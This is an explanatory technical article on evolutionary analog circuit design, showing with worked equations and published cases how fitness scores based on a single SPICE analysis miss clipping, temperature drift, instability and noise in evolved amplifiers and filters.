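# Evolved analog circuits that pass the tests they were scored on and fail the ones they were not

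## How a circuit is evolved and what each test can measure

In evolutionary circuit design, a computer program generates many candidate circuits, tests each one, and breeds new candidates from those that score best. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) describe a NAND gate (a logic circuit whose output is low only when both inputs are high) that they evolved at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The gate gave correct outputs when its inputs changed within microseconds, but when they simulated it with inputs that changed over seconds, its output was wrong.

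The fitness function is the formula that turns a candidate circuit's test results into a score. Unmeasured behavior is anything a circuit does that the fitness function doesn't test, and selection doesn't act to keep it good or make it bad. The NAND gate's response to slow inputs was unmeasured behavior.

### The evolutionary loop

A circuit has a topology, which is how its components are connected, and a sizing, which is the numerical values of those components, such as a resistor's resistance or a transistor's width and length. An evolutionary program must represent both. In later work on a combined NAND/NOR gate, Stoica and colleagues used a list of genes, one per transistor, each holding the transistor's type, connection points and dimensions. Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997) used genetic programming, which evolves small programs that build circuits when run. They used it to produce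 the topology and sizing of eight analog circuits, including a lowpass filter, an amplifier and a temperature sensor.

The evolutionary loop is much the same whatever the encoding. The account below draws on Layzell's *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998) and Parish's *Behavioural Synthesis of Analogue Integrated Circuits* (2010).

1. The program creates a population of circuits at random. Most of them do nothing useful.
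2. It places each circuit in a test fixture, the fixed set of sources, loads and probes around the candidate, and runs the test.
3. It applies the fitness function to the results, usually to get a single number.
4. It selects parents by a lottery that favors high scores. Under one common scheme, linear ranking, typical settings give the best of 500 circuits a 0.22% chance at each draw and the worst 0.18%. The bias is slight, but it operates at every draw in every generation.
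5. It recombines pairs of parents by cutting their descriptions and swapping the pieces. A program might do this to 60% of the selected circuits.
6. It mutates a few of the offspring, changing a connection or a value at random, often at a rate of 5% or less. With too little mutation one early success can take over the population, and with too much the process becomes a random search.
7. It tests the new generation and repeats until a circuit meets the target or the run reaches its limit.

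The program is given no description of what an amplifier is for. Koza and colleagues presented this as a strength of their method, because for each of the eight problems they supplied little more than the number of inputs and outputs, the available component types and a fitness measure. But it also means that an engineer's unstated expectations have almost no way to influence the run. A human designer assumes that a logic gate should work with slow signals as well as fast ones, and Stoica and colleagues point out that this assumption may be left out of the written requirements, and so out of the fitness function.

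### Testing in a simulator or on a chip

The program can score candidate circuits in software or on real hardware. Layzell credits Hugo de Garis with naming these approaches extrinsic and intrinsic evolution. In extrinsic evolution, a simulator scores every candidate, and the experimenter builds only the winner. In intrinsic evolution, the program loads each candidate onto a reconfigurable chip and measures it there. One such chip is the field-programmable transistor array (FPTA), which lets software rewire and resize its transistors.

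Extrinsic evolution needs only a computer, and the experimenter can inspect the voltage at any point in the winning circuit. But it is slow and depends on component models that their makers tuned for conventional use. Intrinsic evolution can be much faster and includes all the physics of the chip. As a result, the winner may depend on peculiarities of one particular chip, and the experimenter often cannot probe its internal connections to check. Stoica and colleagues also tried a mixture they named "mixtrinsic" evolution, which tests candidates in the simulator in some generations and on the hardware in others, so that a circuit that works in only one of them tends to be eliminated.

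Testing a circuit on a physical chip removes the question of whether the simulator is accurate, but the test still covers only the conditions in which it is run. A score from a test at room temperature doesn't measure how the same chip performs when hot.

### SPICE and its analyses

Most extrinsic work uses some version of SPICE, a circuit simulator that Lawrence Nagel originally developed at the University of California, Berkeley. *SPICE Version 2G User's Guide*, by Vladimirescu, Zhang and colleagues, describes it as a program for "nonlinear dc, nonlinear transient, and linear ac analyses". The user chooses which of these analyses to run.

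They all start from one equation. Kundert, in *DC Analysis*, writes it as

i(v(t)) + d/dt q(v(t)) + u(t) = 0

where v is the set of voltages in the circuit, i the currents that depend directly on those voltages, q the stored charge, and u the contribution of the applied sources. It is Kirchhoff's current law: the currents at every connection point add up to zero.

The operating point is the set of steady voltages and currents when no signal is applied. To find it, the simulator holds the sources constant and drops the charge term. That leaves i(v) + u = 0, which is still nonlinear because transistors are nonlinear, so the simulator uses Newton's method. It guesses a set of voltages, replaces the circuit with a linear approximation at that guess, solves the linear problem, and repeats from the new answer until the answers stop changing. A DC sweep repeats this calculation for a series of fixed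 input voltages.

Small-signal AC analysis finds the operating point first and then keeps the linear approximation. If G stands for the conductances and C for the capacitances at that point, the simulator solves

(G + jωC) V = −U

at each frequency ω, where V and U are the amplitudes of small sine waves and j is the square root of −1. Transient analysis keeps the full equation and solves it at one instant after another.

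The table shows what each analysis can contribute to a fitness function. The descriptions follow the *Ngspice User's Manual* (Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026), which documents an open-source descendant of Berkeley SPICE. The faults are examples that follow from the assumptions next to them.

| Analysis | What it computes | What it assumes | A fault it cannot reveal | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
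| Operating point | Steady voltages and currents with constant sources | Nothing changes with time; capacitors act as gaps and inductors as wires | The steady state is unstable, so a real circuit would leave it | Lowest: one nonlinear solution |
| DC sweep | Settled output at each of a series of fixed inputs | The input waits at each value until everything has settled | The output takes far too long to settle | Low: one nonlinear solution per step |
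| Small-signal AC | Gain and phase at each frequency | Signals are small enough for the linear approximation to hold | A signal of ordinary size comes out clipped or distorted | Low: one operating point, then one linear solution per frequency |
| Transient | Output waveform over a chosen interval, for a chosen input | The chosen waveform, interval and starting state represent real use | The circuit fails after the interval ends, or with a slower input | Highest: a nonlinear solution at every time point |
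| Noise | Noise that the circuit's own devices generate, by frequency | Noise is a small, statistically steady disturbance around the operating point | The output recovers slowly after a large step | Moderate: AC analysis plus a contribution from each noise source |
| Repeated runs over temperature | Any of the results above, at several temperatures | Each temperature stays fixed throughout its run | One part of the chip heats up in use and upsets another | The cost of the chosen analysis times the number of temperatures |

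The table includes temperature because it is easy to forget. Ngspice runs every analysis at 27 °C unless the user sets another temperature, so a fitness function that does not specify one tests the circuit only at 27 °C.

The fault in the first row can also undermine the analyses that build on the operating point. Kundert gives the example of a latch, a circuit that stores one bit. It has three steady states, with the output at zero, at the supply voltage, or halfway between. The halfway state is unstable, so the slightest disturbance sends the output to zero or to the supply voltage. The simulator is just as likely to return an unstable solution as a stable one, and it gives no warning. If it returns the halfway state, an AC analysis will compute the circuit's gain in a state that the real circuit could not hold.

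### Why early scores relied on one cheap analysis

A designer working by hand might simulate a circuit only a few dozen times and has time to run everything in the table. An evolutionary run has to simulate every candidate, including the thousands of useless ones. Stoica and colleagues mostly used populations of 40 for 400 generations, a small run that still requires 16,000 evaluations. One extra second of simulation per candidate adds nearly four and a half hours. Genetic programming runs could reach millions of candidates, and at a million the extra second adds more than eleven days of processor time.

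The analyses differ enough in computing time to matter at that scale. As a rough example, an AC analysis at 100 frequencies requires 100 linear solutions once the operating point is known, while a transient analysis with 1,000 time points and four rounds of Newton's method at each requires 4,000. A transient analysis takes even longer if it has to cover slow behavior as well as fast, although SPICE saves some time by taking larger steps when signals change slowly. Simulation time also rises steeply with the number of connection points in the circuit.

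Reliability was probably a consideration too. Newton's method sometimes fails to converge. The simulator then aborts, and the candidate gets no proper score. Parish notes that AC analysis cannot fail this way once it has an operating point, because a linear problem can always be solved directly, while a transient analysis can fail at any time point. He thought DC and AC sweeps were perhaps the most common choices in fitness functions and that transient analysis was less likely to be useful.

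A single sweep was a reasonable way to limit testing, and it may be enough for some circuits. A filter made only of ideal resistors, capacitors and inductors is linear, so its AC response is the same for large signals as for small ones, but this isn't guaranteed for circuits with transistors.

### Combining several results into a score

Even one sweep yields many numbers, and selection needs some way to rank candidates. The usual method is a weighted sum. Parish gives the form

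S = Σ wₓ |T(x) − C(x)|

where T(x) is the target output at test point x, C(x) is the candidate's output there, and wₓ is the importance of that point. A lower S is better. For one lowpass filter, Ricardo Zebulum used weights of 600 for the frequencies the filter should pass and 10 for those it should block. With those weights, an error of 0.1 in the first group costs as much as an error of 6 in the second. Parish warns that finding good weights often takes a lot of trial and error, and that weights which suit one program may not suit another.

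The same approach works for different kinds of requirement, such as gain and power consumption, but then the weights become exchange rates. Take four imaginary amplifiers:

| Amplifier | Gain (dB) | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 3 |
| C | 70 | 8 |
| D | 55 | 4 |

Suppose a circuit's score is its gain minus five points for each milliwatt it uses. B wins with 45, ahead of A and D with 35 each and C with 30. C wins if the penalty is one point per milliwatt, and A wins if it is fifteen. D never wins, whatever the penalty, because B has more gain and uses less power.

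A, B and C form the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. A program can search for the whole front and let an engineer choose from it. This is an advantage over a weighted sum when nobody knows in advance how much extra power to accept for another decibel of gain. Searching for the front does not account for requirements missing from the list of objectives. If B oscillates when someone connects a long cable to its output, it is still on the front, because the program compares designs only on gain and power. Omitting a requirement from a weighted sum is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

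### Unmeasured behavior and simulator error

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their examples come mostly from machine learning, but an evolved circuit that passes its test and fails in use fits the definition well. They also include programs that exploit simulator bugs. For circuits, those cases are best treated separately because the remedy is different.

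SPICE makes errors. Parish describes transient simulations where the numerical method adds ringing that the circuit would not produce, or where the time step is so long that the simulator misses a short pulse. Layzell adds that transistor models can be poor when a circuit uses transistors in unusual ways, as evolved circuits often do. A candidate that gets its score from such an error has not passed the test. Running the same test with a better model or a shorter time step would expose it.

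A circuit can fail on behavior the original test didn't measure even if the simulator was accurate for everything the test did measure. Repeating that test on a more accurate simulator gives the same good result, and testing the built circuit may do so too. The failure appears only under a different test. The JPL gate is a clear example, because a simulation exposed the fault once the inputs changed over seconds instead of microseconds.

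## What a small-signal AC score leaves out, with worked numbers

Most specifications for filters and amplifiers give a gain for each frequency range, so small-signal AC analysis was a natural way to score these circuits. But each AC sweep describes a circuit only for small signals, at one operating point and one temperature.

The worked examples below are constructed illustrations. They use textbook equations, and no evolutionary run produced the circuits in them.

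### Distortion and clipping

A common-emitter stage is a one-transistor amplifier with its input at the base and its output at the collector. In this example, a 15 V supply feeds the collector through a 5 kΩ resistor, the emitter connects to ground, and a steady base voltage sets the collector current at 1 mA. The resistor drops 5 V, which leaves the collector at 10 V.

The collector current I depends exponentially on the voltage between base and emitter:

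I = I_S exp(V_BE / V_T)

Here I_S is a property of the transistor and V_T, the thermal voltage, is about 25.85 mV at 27 °C. AC analysis replaces the exponential with its slope at the operating point, which is I/V_T. Multiplying the slope by the collector resistance R gives the size of the gain:

gain = IR / V_T = 5 / 0.02585 ≈ 193

The gain is about 46 dB, and the formula for it does not include the input amplitude. Engineers often set the AC source to 1 V to read the output voltage directly as the gain. For this stage, the simulator would then report an output of 193 V, although the supply is only 15 V.

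The real current follows the exponential. When a signal v adds to the base voltage, the current becomes

I exp(v/V_T) = I [1 + v/V_T + (v/V_T)²/2 + …]

AC analysis keeps only the v/V_T term. If v is a sine wave with peak V, the squared term adds a component at twice the input frequency, with a relative amplitude of V²/(4V_T²). Dividing by the amplitude of the wanted component, V/V_T, gives

second-harmonic distortion ≈ V / (4V_T)

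For a 10 mV peak input, the second-harmonic distortion is 10/103.4, or nearly 10%. At a 50 mV peak, the transistor would have to draw 6.9 times its resting current, and the resistor would have to drop about 35 V. The resistor cannot drop that much, so the bottom of the output wave flattens.

| Input peak | Swing each way, by AC analysis | Actual swing down | Actual swing up | Second harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
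| 1 mV | 0.19 V | 0.20 V | 0.19 V | 1% |
| 10 mV | 1.93 V | 2.36 V | 1.60 V | 10% |
| 50 mV | 9.67 V | 9.8 V, clipped | 4.28 V | Too large for the formula |

The output starts to clip at an input of about 28 mV, if the collector can fall to 0.2 V. Selecting for AC gain lowers this threshold. Gain is proportional to the voltage across the collector resistor, so a mutation that raises the drop from 5 V to 12 V also raises the gain from 193 to 464. The collector now rests at 3 V, and the output clips once the input reaches about 5 mV.

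Switching to transient analysis helps only if the scoring formula penalizes the right faults in the waveform. Bielik (2017), in *Evolutionary Analog Amplifier Optimisation*, evolved component values for a common-emitter stage by comparing its simulated output with an ideal 2 kHz sine wave. In one result, one half of the wave was still much larger than the other. Bielik then multiplied the score by a penalty for unequal peaks, which produced symmetrical waves that were often distorted in other ways. The final version rejected candidates whose peak and trough differed by more than 25%.

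A program can also score distortion directly. Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes (2024), in *Analog Flat-Level Circuit Synthesis With Genetic Algorithms*, evolved amplifiers for gain and low total harmonic distortion. Total harmonic distortion measures the strength of all the unwanted harmonics relative to the wanted frequency.

### Temperature

A warmer transistor needs less base voltage for the same current, by about 2 mV per °C. If the base voltage stays fixed, warming the transistor by 10 °C has about the same effect as adding 20 mV to the input, and the collector current roughly doubles.

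If the current doubles exactly every 10 °C, the resistor in the example drops 2.5 V at 17 °C, 5 V at 27 °C and 10 V at 37 °C. The AC gain at those temperatures is about 100, 193 and 374. At about 43 °C, 16 °C above the test temperature, the resistor takes nearly the whole supply voltage. The transistor saturates, meaning its collector voltage can fall no further, and the stage almost stops amplifying.

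AC analysis can show this fault, because a second sweep at 37 °C would give almost twice the gain. A score based on one sweep at the simulator's default of 27 °C omits it.

Engineers normally prevent the problem with a resistor between the emitter and ground. Extra current raises the emitter voltage, which reduces the base-emitter voltage and limits the increase in current. With 1 V across that resistor, warming the stage by 20 °C raises its current by only about 4%. The resistor also lowers the gain, so engineers often put a capacitor across part or all of it, as Bielik explains. The capacitor carries the signal around the resistor, while the steady current still flows through the resistor.

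At frequencies where the capacitor works well, a stage with both parts can have the same AC gain as a stage with neither. Many evolutionary programs penalize the number of components to stop circuits from growing without limit. With that penalty, the stage with neither part gets the higher AC score, even though it fails when warm.

### Stability and phase margin

Consider two circuits with the responses

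A / (1 + s/p) and A / (1 − s/p)

where s is the complex frequency, equal to jω for a steady sine wave. At every frequency ω both have the magnitude A/√(1 + ω²/p²), so a score based on magnitude cannot separate them. After a small disturbance, though, the output of A/(1 + s/p) decays as exp(−pt), while the output of A/(1 − s/p) grows as exp(pt). If p corresponds to 1 kHz, a disturbance of 1 µV grows to 10 V in under 3 milliseconds. The AC result for that circuit describes a steady sine wave that it could never produce.

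A simple wiring mistake creates such a pair. A voltage follower is an amplifier whose output connects back to its inverting input, so the output copies the input. If the amplifier's gain is G, the follower's gain is G/(1 + G). Swapping the amplifier's two inputs turns the negative feedback into positive feedback and changes the follower's gain to G/(G − 1). With G = 1,000 at low frequencies, the correct follower has a gain of 0.999 and the miswired one has a gain of 1.001. Both pass a score that tolerates a 1% error.

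The miswired follower's transfer function has the form A/(1 − s/p), and a real circuit wired this way would swing to one of its supply voltages and stay there. Scoring phase as well as gain might not reveal the error. If the amplifier's gain starts to fall at 1 kHz, the two followers differ in phase by only about 1° at 10 kHz. With an ideal operational amplifier (op-amp), which has infinite gain, they do not differ at all, because the simulator represents the op-amp by the equation V₊ = V₋, which stays the same when the inputs are exchanged.

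Correctly wired feedback can also cause oscillation. An amplifier delays high frequencies, and if the delay reaches half a cycle, the signal that should oppose the input reinforces it. Whether the circuit then oscillates depends on the loop gain, which is the amplifier's gain times the fraction of the output fed back. For a steady oscillation, a signal must return from its trip around the loop with the same size and phase (Aggarwal, 2003, *Evolving Sinusoidal Oscillators Using Genetic Algorithms*).

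Suppose that an amplifier has three identical stages, each of which contributes a factor 1/(1 + s/p). Its loop gain is

L / (1 + s/p)³

where L is the value at low frequencies. The feedback connection inverts the signal, which supplies 180° of phase shift. The three stages supply the other 180° when each contributes 60°, which happens at ω = √3 p. At that frequency each stage divides the signal by √(1 + 3) = 2, so together they divide it by 8. If L is 8, the signal comes back at exactly its original size. If L is greater than 8, it comes back larger each time and the circuit oscillates.

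An amplifier with a gain of 60 dB multiplies its input by 1,000. As a follower it feeds back its whole output, so L is 1,000, which is 125 times the limit. It is stable only with weaker feedback, in circuits with an overall gain above about 111. A score for gain without feedback would be the same whether the amplifier is used as a follower, where it is unstable, or in a circuit with a gain of 200, where it is stable.

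Phase margin is the extra phase lag, in degrees, that would bring a feedback amplifier to the point of sustained oscillation. Engineers measure it at the frequency where the loop gain has fallen to one, and often ask for at least 45° or 60°. In the three-stage follower, the loop gain reaches one at ω ≈ 9.95p, where each stage shifts the phase by about 84°. The total shift is 253°, so the phase margin is 180° − 253° = −73°.

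The usual remedy is to slow one stage with a capacitor, so that the loop gain falls to one before the other stages add much delay. To give this follower a phase margin of 60°, the capacitor must slow that stage by a factor of about 3,500. The amplifier keeps its 60 dB of gain at low frequencies, but its bandwidth without feedback shrinks by a factor of about 1,800. A search that scores circuits on gain and bandwidth but not phase margin would therefore eliminate the stable version.

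The remedy is easy to apply when the requirements include phase margin. *AnalogSAGE* (2025) describes a design system that combines language-model agents with a numerical optimizer. The system's first design for one op-amp missed its 60° phase-margin target. The system then retrieved advice to add Miller compensation, a capacitor connected across an amplifying stage. The revised op-amp reached 63.8° with a gain of 72.88 dB.

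AC analysis can supply phase margin if the test fixture measures the signal going around the feedback loop. *SAFTAC* (2026), which tests circuits designed by language models, does this for some types of circuit by combining several AC responses. For other types, its fixtures run only an operating-point analysis and AC sweeps to extract gain, bandwidth and power. Even a measured phase margin holds only for small signals at one operating point and one load. A long cable or a large capacitor at the output adds delay and reduces the margin.

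### Noise

Every resistor generates a small random voltage because of the thermal motion of its electrons. Its effective (root-mean-square) value is

v = √(4kTRB)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, R the resistance and B the bandwidth. Over a bandwidth of 20 kHz at room temperature, a 1 kΩ resistor generates about 0.58 µV and a 1 MΩ resistor about 18 µV.

When either a 1 kΩ or a 1 MΩ resistor connects a signal source to an amplifier that draws almost no input current, hardly any signal voltage drops across it. Even if the amplifier's input has a capacitance of 1 pF, the 1 MΩ resistor reduces the signal by less than 1% at 20 kHz, so the AC scores are practically equal. But a 100 µV signal is about 170 times larger than the noise from the 1 kΩ resistor and only about 5 times larger than the noise from the 1 MΩ one. Without a noise analysis to expose this difference,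 selection hardly favors 1 kΩ over 1 MΩ.

### Why AC scores are safer for passive filters

A filter made only of ideal resistors, capacitors and inductors avoids most of these faults. It is linear, so it cannot clip or distort, and it has no transistor whose operating point can drift. It also has no power supply to replace the energy lost in its resistors, so it cannot start oscillating by itself.

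The gain and phase of a stable linear circuit at all frequencies determine its output for every input. A score that covers both is therefore close to a complete test of an ideal passive filter with a fixed source and load.

Many scores cover only gain. Some passive networks have the response (1 − s/p)/(1 + s/p), whose magnitude is one at every frequency, so they get the same gain score as a plain wire. But when the input steps from 0 to 1 V, the output of such a network first jumps to −1 V and then climbs to +1 V.

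A small-signal AC score also leaves out ringing. *Towards Evolving Electronic Circuits for Autonomous Space Applications*, by Lohn, Colombano and colleagues, includes a target for evolved filters that a third-order Butterworth filter, a standard design with a very smooth gain curve, can meet. A third-order Butterworth filter overshoots by about 8% when its input steps suddenly, and an evolved circuit that reproduced its response exactly would do the same. That overshoot probably matters little in an audio filter, but it could trigger a false alarm in a circuit that detects when a signal crosses a threshold.

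A filter's response also depends on its load. A 1 kΩ resistor followed by a 159 nF capacitor to ground makes a lowpass filter with a cutoff of 1 kHz if nothing else connects to the output. Connecting a 1 kΩ load halves the output at low frequencies and moves the cutoff to 2 kHz. An AC sweep shows both changes only if the test fixture includes that load.

Real components also differ from ideal ones. Their values change with frequency at high frequencies, and manufacturers sell only certain values. The method in *Practical passive filter synthesis using genetic programming* accounts for both as it evolves high-frequency filters.

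Conventional filter design has a similar weakness. Aggarwal, Jin and O'Reilly, in *Filter Approximation Using Explicit Time and Frequency Domain Specifications*, point out that the standard mathematical derivations use only some of the specifications and leave the rest as side effects. They used particle swarm optimization, another population-based search method, to set targets for all of the specifications. Scoring on AC response alone was common in evolutionary work, but some of the earliest studies also scored time response. *Automatic Analogue Network Synthesis using Genetic Algorithms* (1995) reports passive circuits evolved to both frequency and time specifications, and Grimbleby (1997), in *Automatic synthesis of active electronic networks using genetic algorithms*, did the same for circuits with one op-amp.

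### Evolved circuits scored on frequency response

The equations show that a circuit can get an excellent AC score and still clip, drift or oscillate. But few published reports describe a different kind of test on an evolved circuit with such a score.

Parish provides the clearest comparison, though for passive filters. In one series of experiments, he scored candidates on their poles and zeros, the complex frequencies at which a circuit's response becomes infinite or zero. These determine the shape of the frequency response but not its overall level. The evolved filters had nearly the right shape, but their attenuation was, in his words, "essentially random". One had a 20.75 kΩ input resistor that weakened even the signals the filter was supposed to pass. He found this by running an AC sweep after evolution finished.

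He then evolved one of these filters again, scoring it on gain at 401 frequencies from 1 Hz to 10 kHz. One run in five met the target, which allowed an average error of 0.01 V per frequency. The attenuation was much better. But although the circuit passed, its gain curve had too few ripples and fell off too slowly, and its phase was far from the target circuit's. Parish was not surprised by the phase error, since the program had no information about the phase he wanted. With each score, evolution improved the property being measured but not reliably the other one.

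Parish also evolved active filters (filters containing amplifying devices), with a cutoff of 1 kHz and a score based on gain alone. The program could use transistors, resistors and capacitors, but never quite reached its target in five runs of 1,000 generations. Its best circuit still had close to the intended phase, so an unscored property can turn out well by luck. Parish could not identify the function of any group of transistors in the circuit, and one transistor seemed to do nothing.

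When Parish supplied complete op-amps instead, all five runs succeeded within 20 generations. The best circuit used three op-amps joined by a complex set of positive and negative feedback loops. A gain curve is least informative about stability in circuits of this kind. Parish gives the circuit's frequency and phase responses, but these cannot show whether it would oscillate or how large a signal it could handle.

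Durev and Gadjeva (2009), in *An Approach to Analog Circuit Synthesis using Genetic Algorithms*, scored an active highpass filter on both gain and phase. They started from a known filter with two op-amps, kept the op-amps and two other components fixed, and let the program choose the values and connections of the remaining four. They then simulated the evolved circuit in PSpice, a commercial version of SPICE, and its frequency and phase curves were indistinguishable from the original's. This was a good check of their own software, but it was the same kind of test that had produced the score. The program also treated the op-amps as ideal, so its score could not have distinguished negative feedback from positive. Starting from a working design made it less likely that the evolved circuit would have the wrong kind of feedback, but did not rule it out.

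The best evidence from circuits with amplifying devices comes from oscillators, which engineers want to oscillate. Aggarwal's program scored candidates on a linear formula and ran no SPICE simulation. For a simple sine-wave oscillator, the formula reduces to

as² + bs + c = 0

where a, b and c depend on the component values. The circuit can sustain a sine wave if b is zero and a and c have the same sign. The program checked whether b contained both positive and negative terms, so that some choice of values might cancel them, and whether a and c had terms of the same sign. Aggarwal acknowledged that this was incomplete, because the values that make b zero might also give a and c opposite signs. An earlier exhaustive study of op-amp oscillators had found no such case.

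He avoided transient analysis because a circuit with the right connections oscillates only at particular component values, so simulating it with any others would make a good topology look worthless. But the linear formula cannot predict the size of the oscillation, and it relied on a simplified model of the amplifying device.

In *Automatic design of trustworthy sine-wave oscillators using genetic algorithms*, Aggarwal, Jain and colleagues later used this approach to find a family of 14 oscillators built around a more complex amplifying device. When they then simulated the circuits in SPICE with one version of the device, seven were stable and seven were unstable. A different version might have given another split. They also built one of their other evolved oscillators from real components, and it worked.

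Published results for evolved amplifiers are often too incomplete to judge. Campilho-Gomes and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe a seven-transistor amplifier with a claimed gain of 55 dB, but its designers did not report its linearity, output offset, dynamic range or bandwidth. Another evolved amplifier had a gain of 63.16 dB and consumed 9.34 W, but its designers measured it with negative feedback. Such feedback makes an amplifier more linear and widens its bandwidth, so those results do not show how the amplifier behaves without it.

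Zebulum, Pacheco and Vellasco (1999) evolved an amplifier for an AM radio receiver, first scoring it on frequency response alone and then adding three more objectives.

A time-domain test can also be too short or too gentle to reveal many faults. *LOADBench* (2026), a set of op-amp designs for machine-learning research, includes measurements of much more than gain, such as phase margin, offset and how fast the output can change. Its documentation still warns that some designs may have time-domain faults that its short transient simulation missed.

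Lohn and colleagues scored two evolved amplifiers on DC measurements of gain, offset and linearity, then tested them with a 1 kHz sine wave of 1 µV amplitude. Both amplifiers reproduced it cleanly, with gains of about 75 dB and 85 dB. The output signals were only about 5 mV and 19 mV, on top of steady offsets of 3.64 V and 5.44 V. In the common-emitter stage above, a 1 µV input would cause about 0.001% distortion, so a transient analysis would reveal little that an AC analysis had not.

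## Stanford amplifiers and computing circuits scored on a DC sweep

A DC sweep has almost the opposite limits from an AC sweep. It shows clipping, curvature and a badly placed operating point, but it records only settled outputs, so it doesn't show how the output changes over time. In the 1990s John Koza's group at Stanford University used DC sweeps to score evolved amplifiers and circuits that compute mathematical functions.

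### How the 60 dB amplifier got its score

*Evolution of a Low-Distortion, Low-Bias 60 Decibel Op Amp* (Koza, Andre and colleagues, 1996) reported an amplifier that multiplies its input by 1,000. *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Bennett and colleagues) later outlined how such a circuit was scored.

Every candidate circuit grew inside a test fixture with a signal source, a source resistor, a load resistor, an output probe, other fixed components and a few plain wires. The evolving programs could replace the wires with resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors. SPICE computed the circuit's settled output at five DC input voltages. An ideal inverting amplifier would reverse the sign of each input and multiply it by 1,000. The score was the sum of four penalties: one for missing gain, one for bias (a nonzero output where it should be zero volts) and two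 for curvature.

These invented readings show how five outputs can supply all four penalties:

| Input | −10 mV | −5 mV | 0 mV | 5 mV | 10 mV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal output | 10 V | 5 V | 0 V | −5 V | −10 V |
| Imaginary candidate | 9.6 V | 5.2 V | 0.2 V | −4.8 V | −8.4 V |

The candidate's output falls by 18 V as its input rises by 20 mV, a gain of 900, or 59.1 dB. Its bias is 0.2 V. The slope is 880 between the first two readings and 720 between the last two. Both would be 900 on a straight line, so its score includes a small penalty for the first slope and a larger one for the second.

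### What "low distortion" meant

In this score, low distortion means that the settled outputs lie on a straight line, unlike low harmonic distortion, which describes the response to a changing signal.

For a slow signal, the two are closely related. If the output falls 1% short at the peaks of a sine wave because the curve flattens smoothly at both ends, the third harmonic is about 0.25% of the wanted signal. But five points can miss a fault that lies between them. For example, an output stage may use one transistor for positive voltages and another for negative ones, with neither conducting until the previous stage supplies 0.6 V. If the previous stage has a gain of 1,000, inputs smaller than 0.6 mV produce no output. At the five inputs in the table, the outputs would be 9.4, 4.4, 0, −4.4 and −9.4 V. These give a gain of 940 with no bias, and the slope at each end is only about 6% too steep,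 so the amplifier would still score fairly well.

An amplifier whose DC curve is perfectly straight can also distort fast signals. Suppose one stage must charge a 100 pF capacitor and can supply at most 50 µA. The output can then change by no more than 0.5 V per microsecond. A sine wave with a 10 V peak changes by up to 0.06 V per microsecond at 1 kHz, which is within that limit, but by up to 1.26 V per microsecond at 20 kHz. The amplifier would turn the faster wave into a smaller, roughly triangular one.

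### Tests after the run

The best 60 dB amplifier appeared in generation 109. Koza and colleagues ran it and their other evolved circuits through a second simulator, MicroSim. For the amplifier, they reported a transient analysis at 1,000 Hz and an AC sweep, neither of which had counted toward its score.

| Behavior | Part of the score? | Result for the best circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for settled inputs | Yes | 60 dB |
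| Bias | Yes | 0.2 V in the DC sweep, 0.18 V in the transient test |
| Gain at 1,000 Hz | No | 59.7 dB in both the transient and AC tests |
| Total harmonic distortion at 1,000 Hz | No | 0.17% |
| Bandwidth | No | 79,333 Hz |

The behavior that was not scored turned out well, at least in these tests. The title of the 1996 report already included the phrase "good frequency generalization". The distortion figure is some evidence against a dead zone of the kind described above, but it is weaker evidence without the amplitude of the test signal, because a large signal spends little time near zero.

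The bandwidth explains much of the agreement. A 1,000 Hz signal is at about 1/80 of the amplifier's bandwidth, so the output stays very close to its settled value throughout the cycle, and the DC curve predicts it well. But nothing in the score favored that bandwidth, because a DC analysis treats a capacitor of any value as an open circuit. If a 10 kΩ resistor feeds a capacitor to ground, the pair starts to block signals above about 16 MHz when the capacitor is 1 pF, and above about 16 Hz when it is 1 µF. A mutation from one value to the other would leave all five outputs, and therefore the score, the same.

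The four penalties did not cover gain at any frequency above zero, stability, noise, power consumption, or behavior at another temperature or with another load. SPICE could have measured most of these. *Method and apparatus for automated design of complex structures using genetic programming*, a patent on the same approach, lists transient, AC, noise, small-signal distortion, sensitivity and pole-zero analyses among the simulator's functions. A DC sweep assumes that the settled state is stable, but a pole-zero analysis would show whether it was.

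Additional tests would have taken a lot of computing time. Koza and colleagues used a population of 640,000 spread over 64 processors running at 80 MHz. By generation 109, that meant about 70 million candidates. One extra second of simulation for each would have added almost 13 days, with all the processors working at once. In 2004 the group did score another amplifier on sixteen requirements.

### The 96 dB amplifier

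In 1997 the group reported a second amplifier with a gain of 96 dB, or 64,860 to 1, and again described it as low in distortion. At this gain a DC sweep needs much smaller inputs. A 10 mV input would require a 649 V output, so the sweep must stay within about ±0.15 mV to keep the output within ±10 V.

Bias is also harder to control at higher gain. The 60 dB amplifier's 0.2 V output error corresponds to 0.2 mV at its input. The same input error at a gain of 64,860 would shift the output by 13 V, close to or beyond many supply voltages.

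The arithmetic for temperature is similar. Designers cancel most of the 2 mV per °C drift in base-emitter voltage by pairing transistors whose changes oppose each other. If a circuit cancels 99% of the drift, 20 µV per °C remains at the input. That moves the output by 0.02 V per °C at a gain of 1,000 and by 1.3 V per °C at a gain of 64,860. A circuit that scores excellently at one temperature could have its output stuck at a supply voltage after warming by 10 °C. Engineers normally control this drift with feedback around the amplifier, but the circuit must then also be stable with that feedback. These figures illustrate the risk and are not measurements of the evolved circuit.

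### Circuits that compute square roots and steer robots

A computational circuit outputs a voltage that is a mathematical function of its input voltage. Koza and colleagues evolved one for the square root and scored it on a DC sweep of 21 equally spaced inputs. They give the range as −250 to 250 mV, although negative numbers have no real square root, and later work on the same task uses 0 to 500 mV. The score was a weighted sum of the errors at the 21 points. The best circuit, from generation 60, had 36 transistors, two diodes and 12 resistors, and its outputs were almost exactly right.

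The circuit had no capacitors, which makes a very slow response less likely, because only the small capacitances inside the transistors and diodes could delay the output. But their absence was luck, since the program was free to add them.

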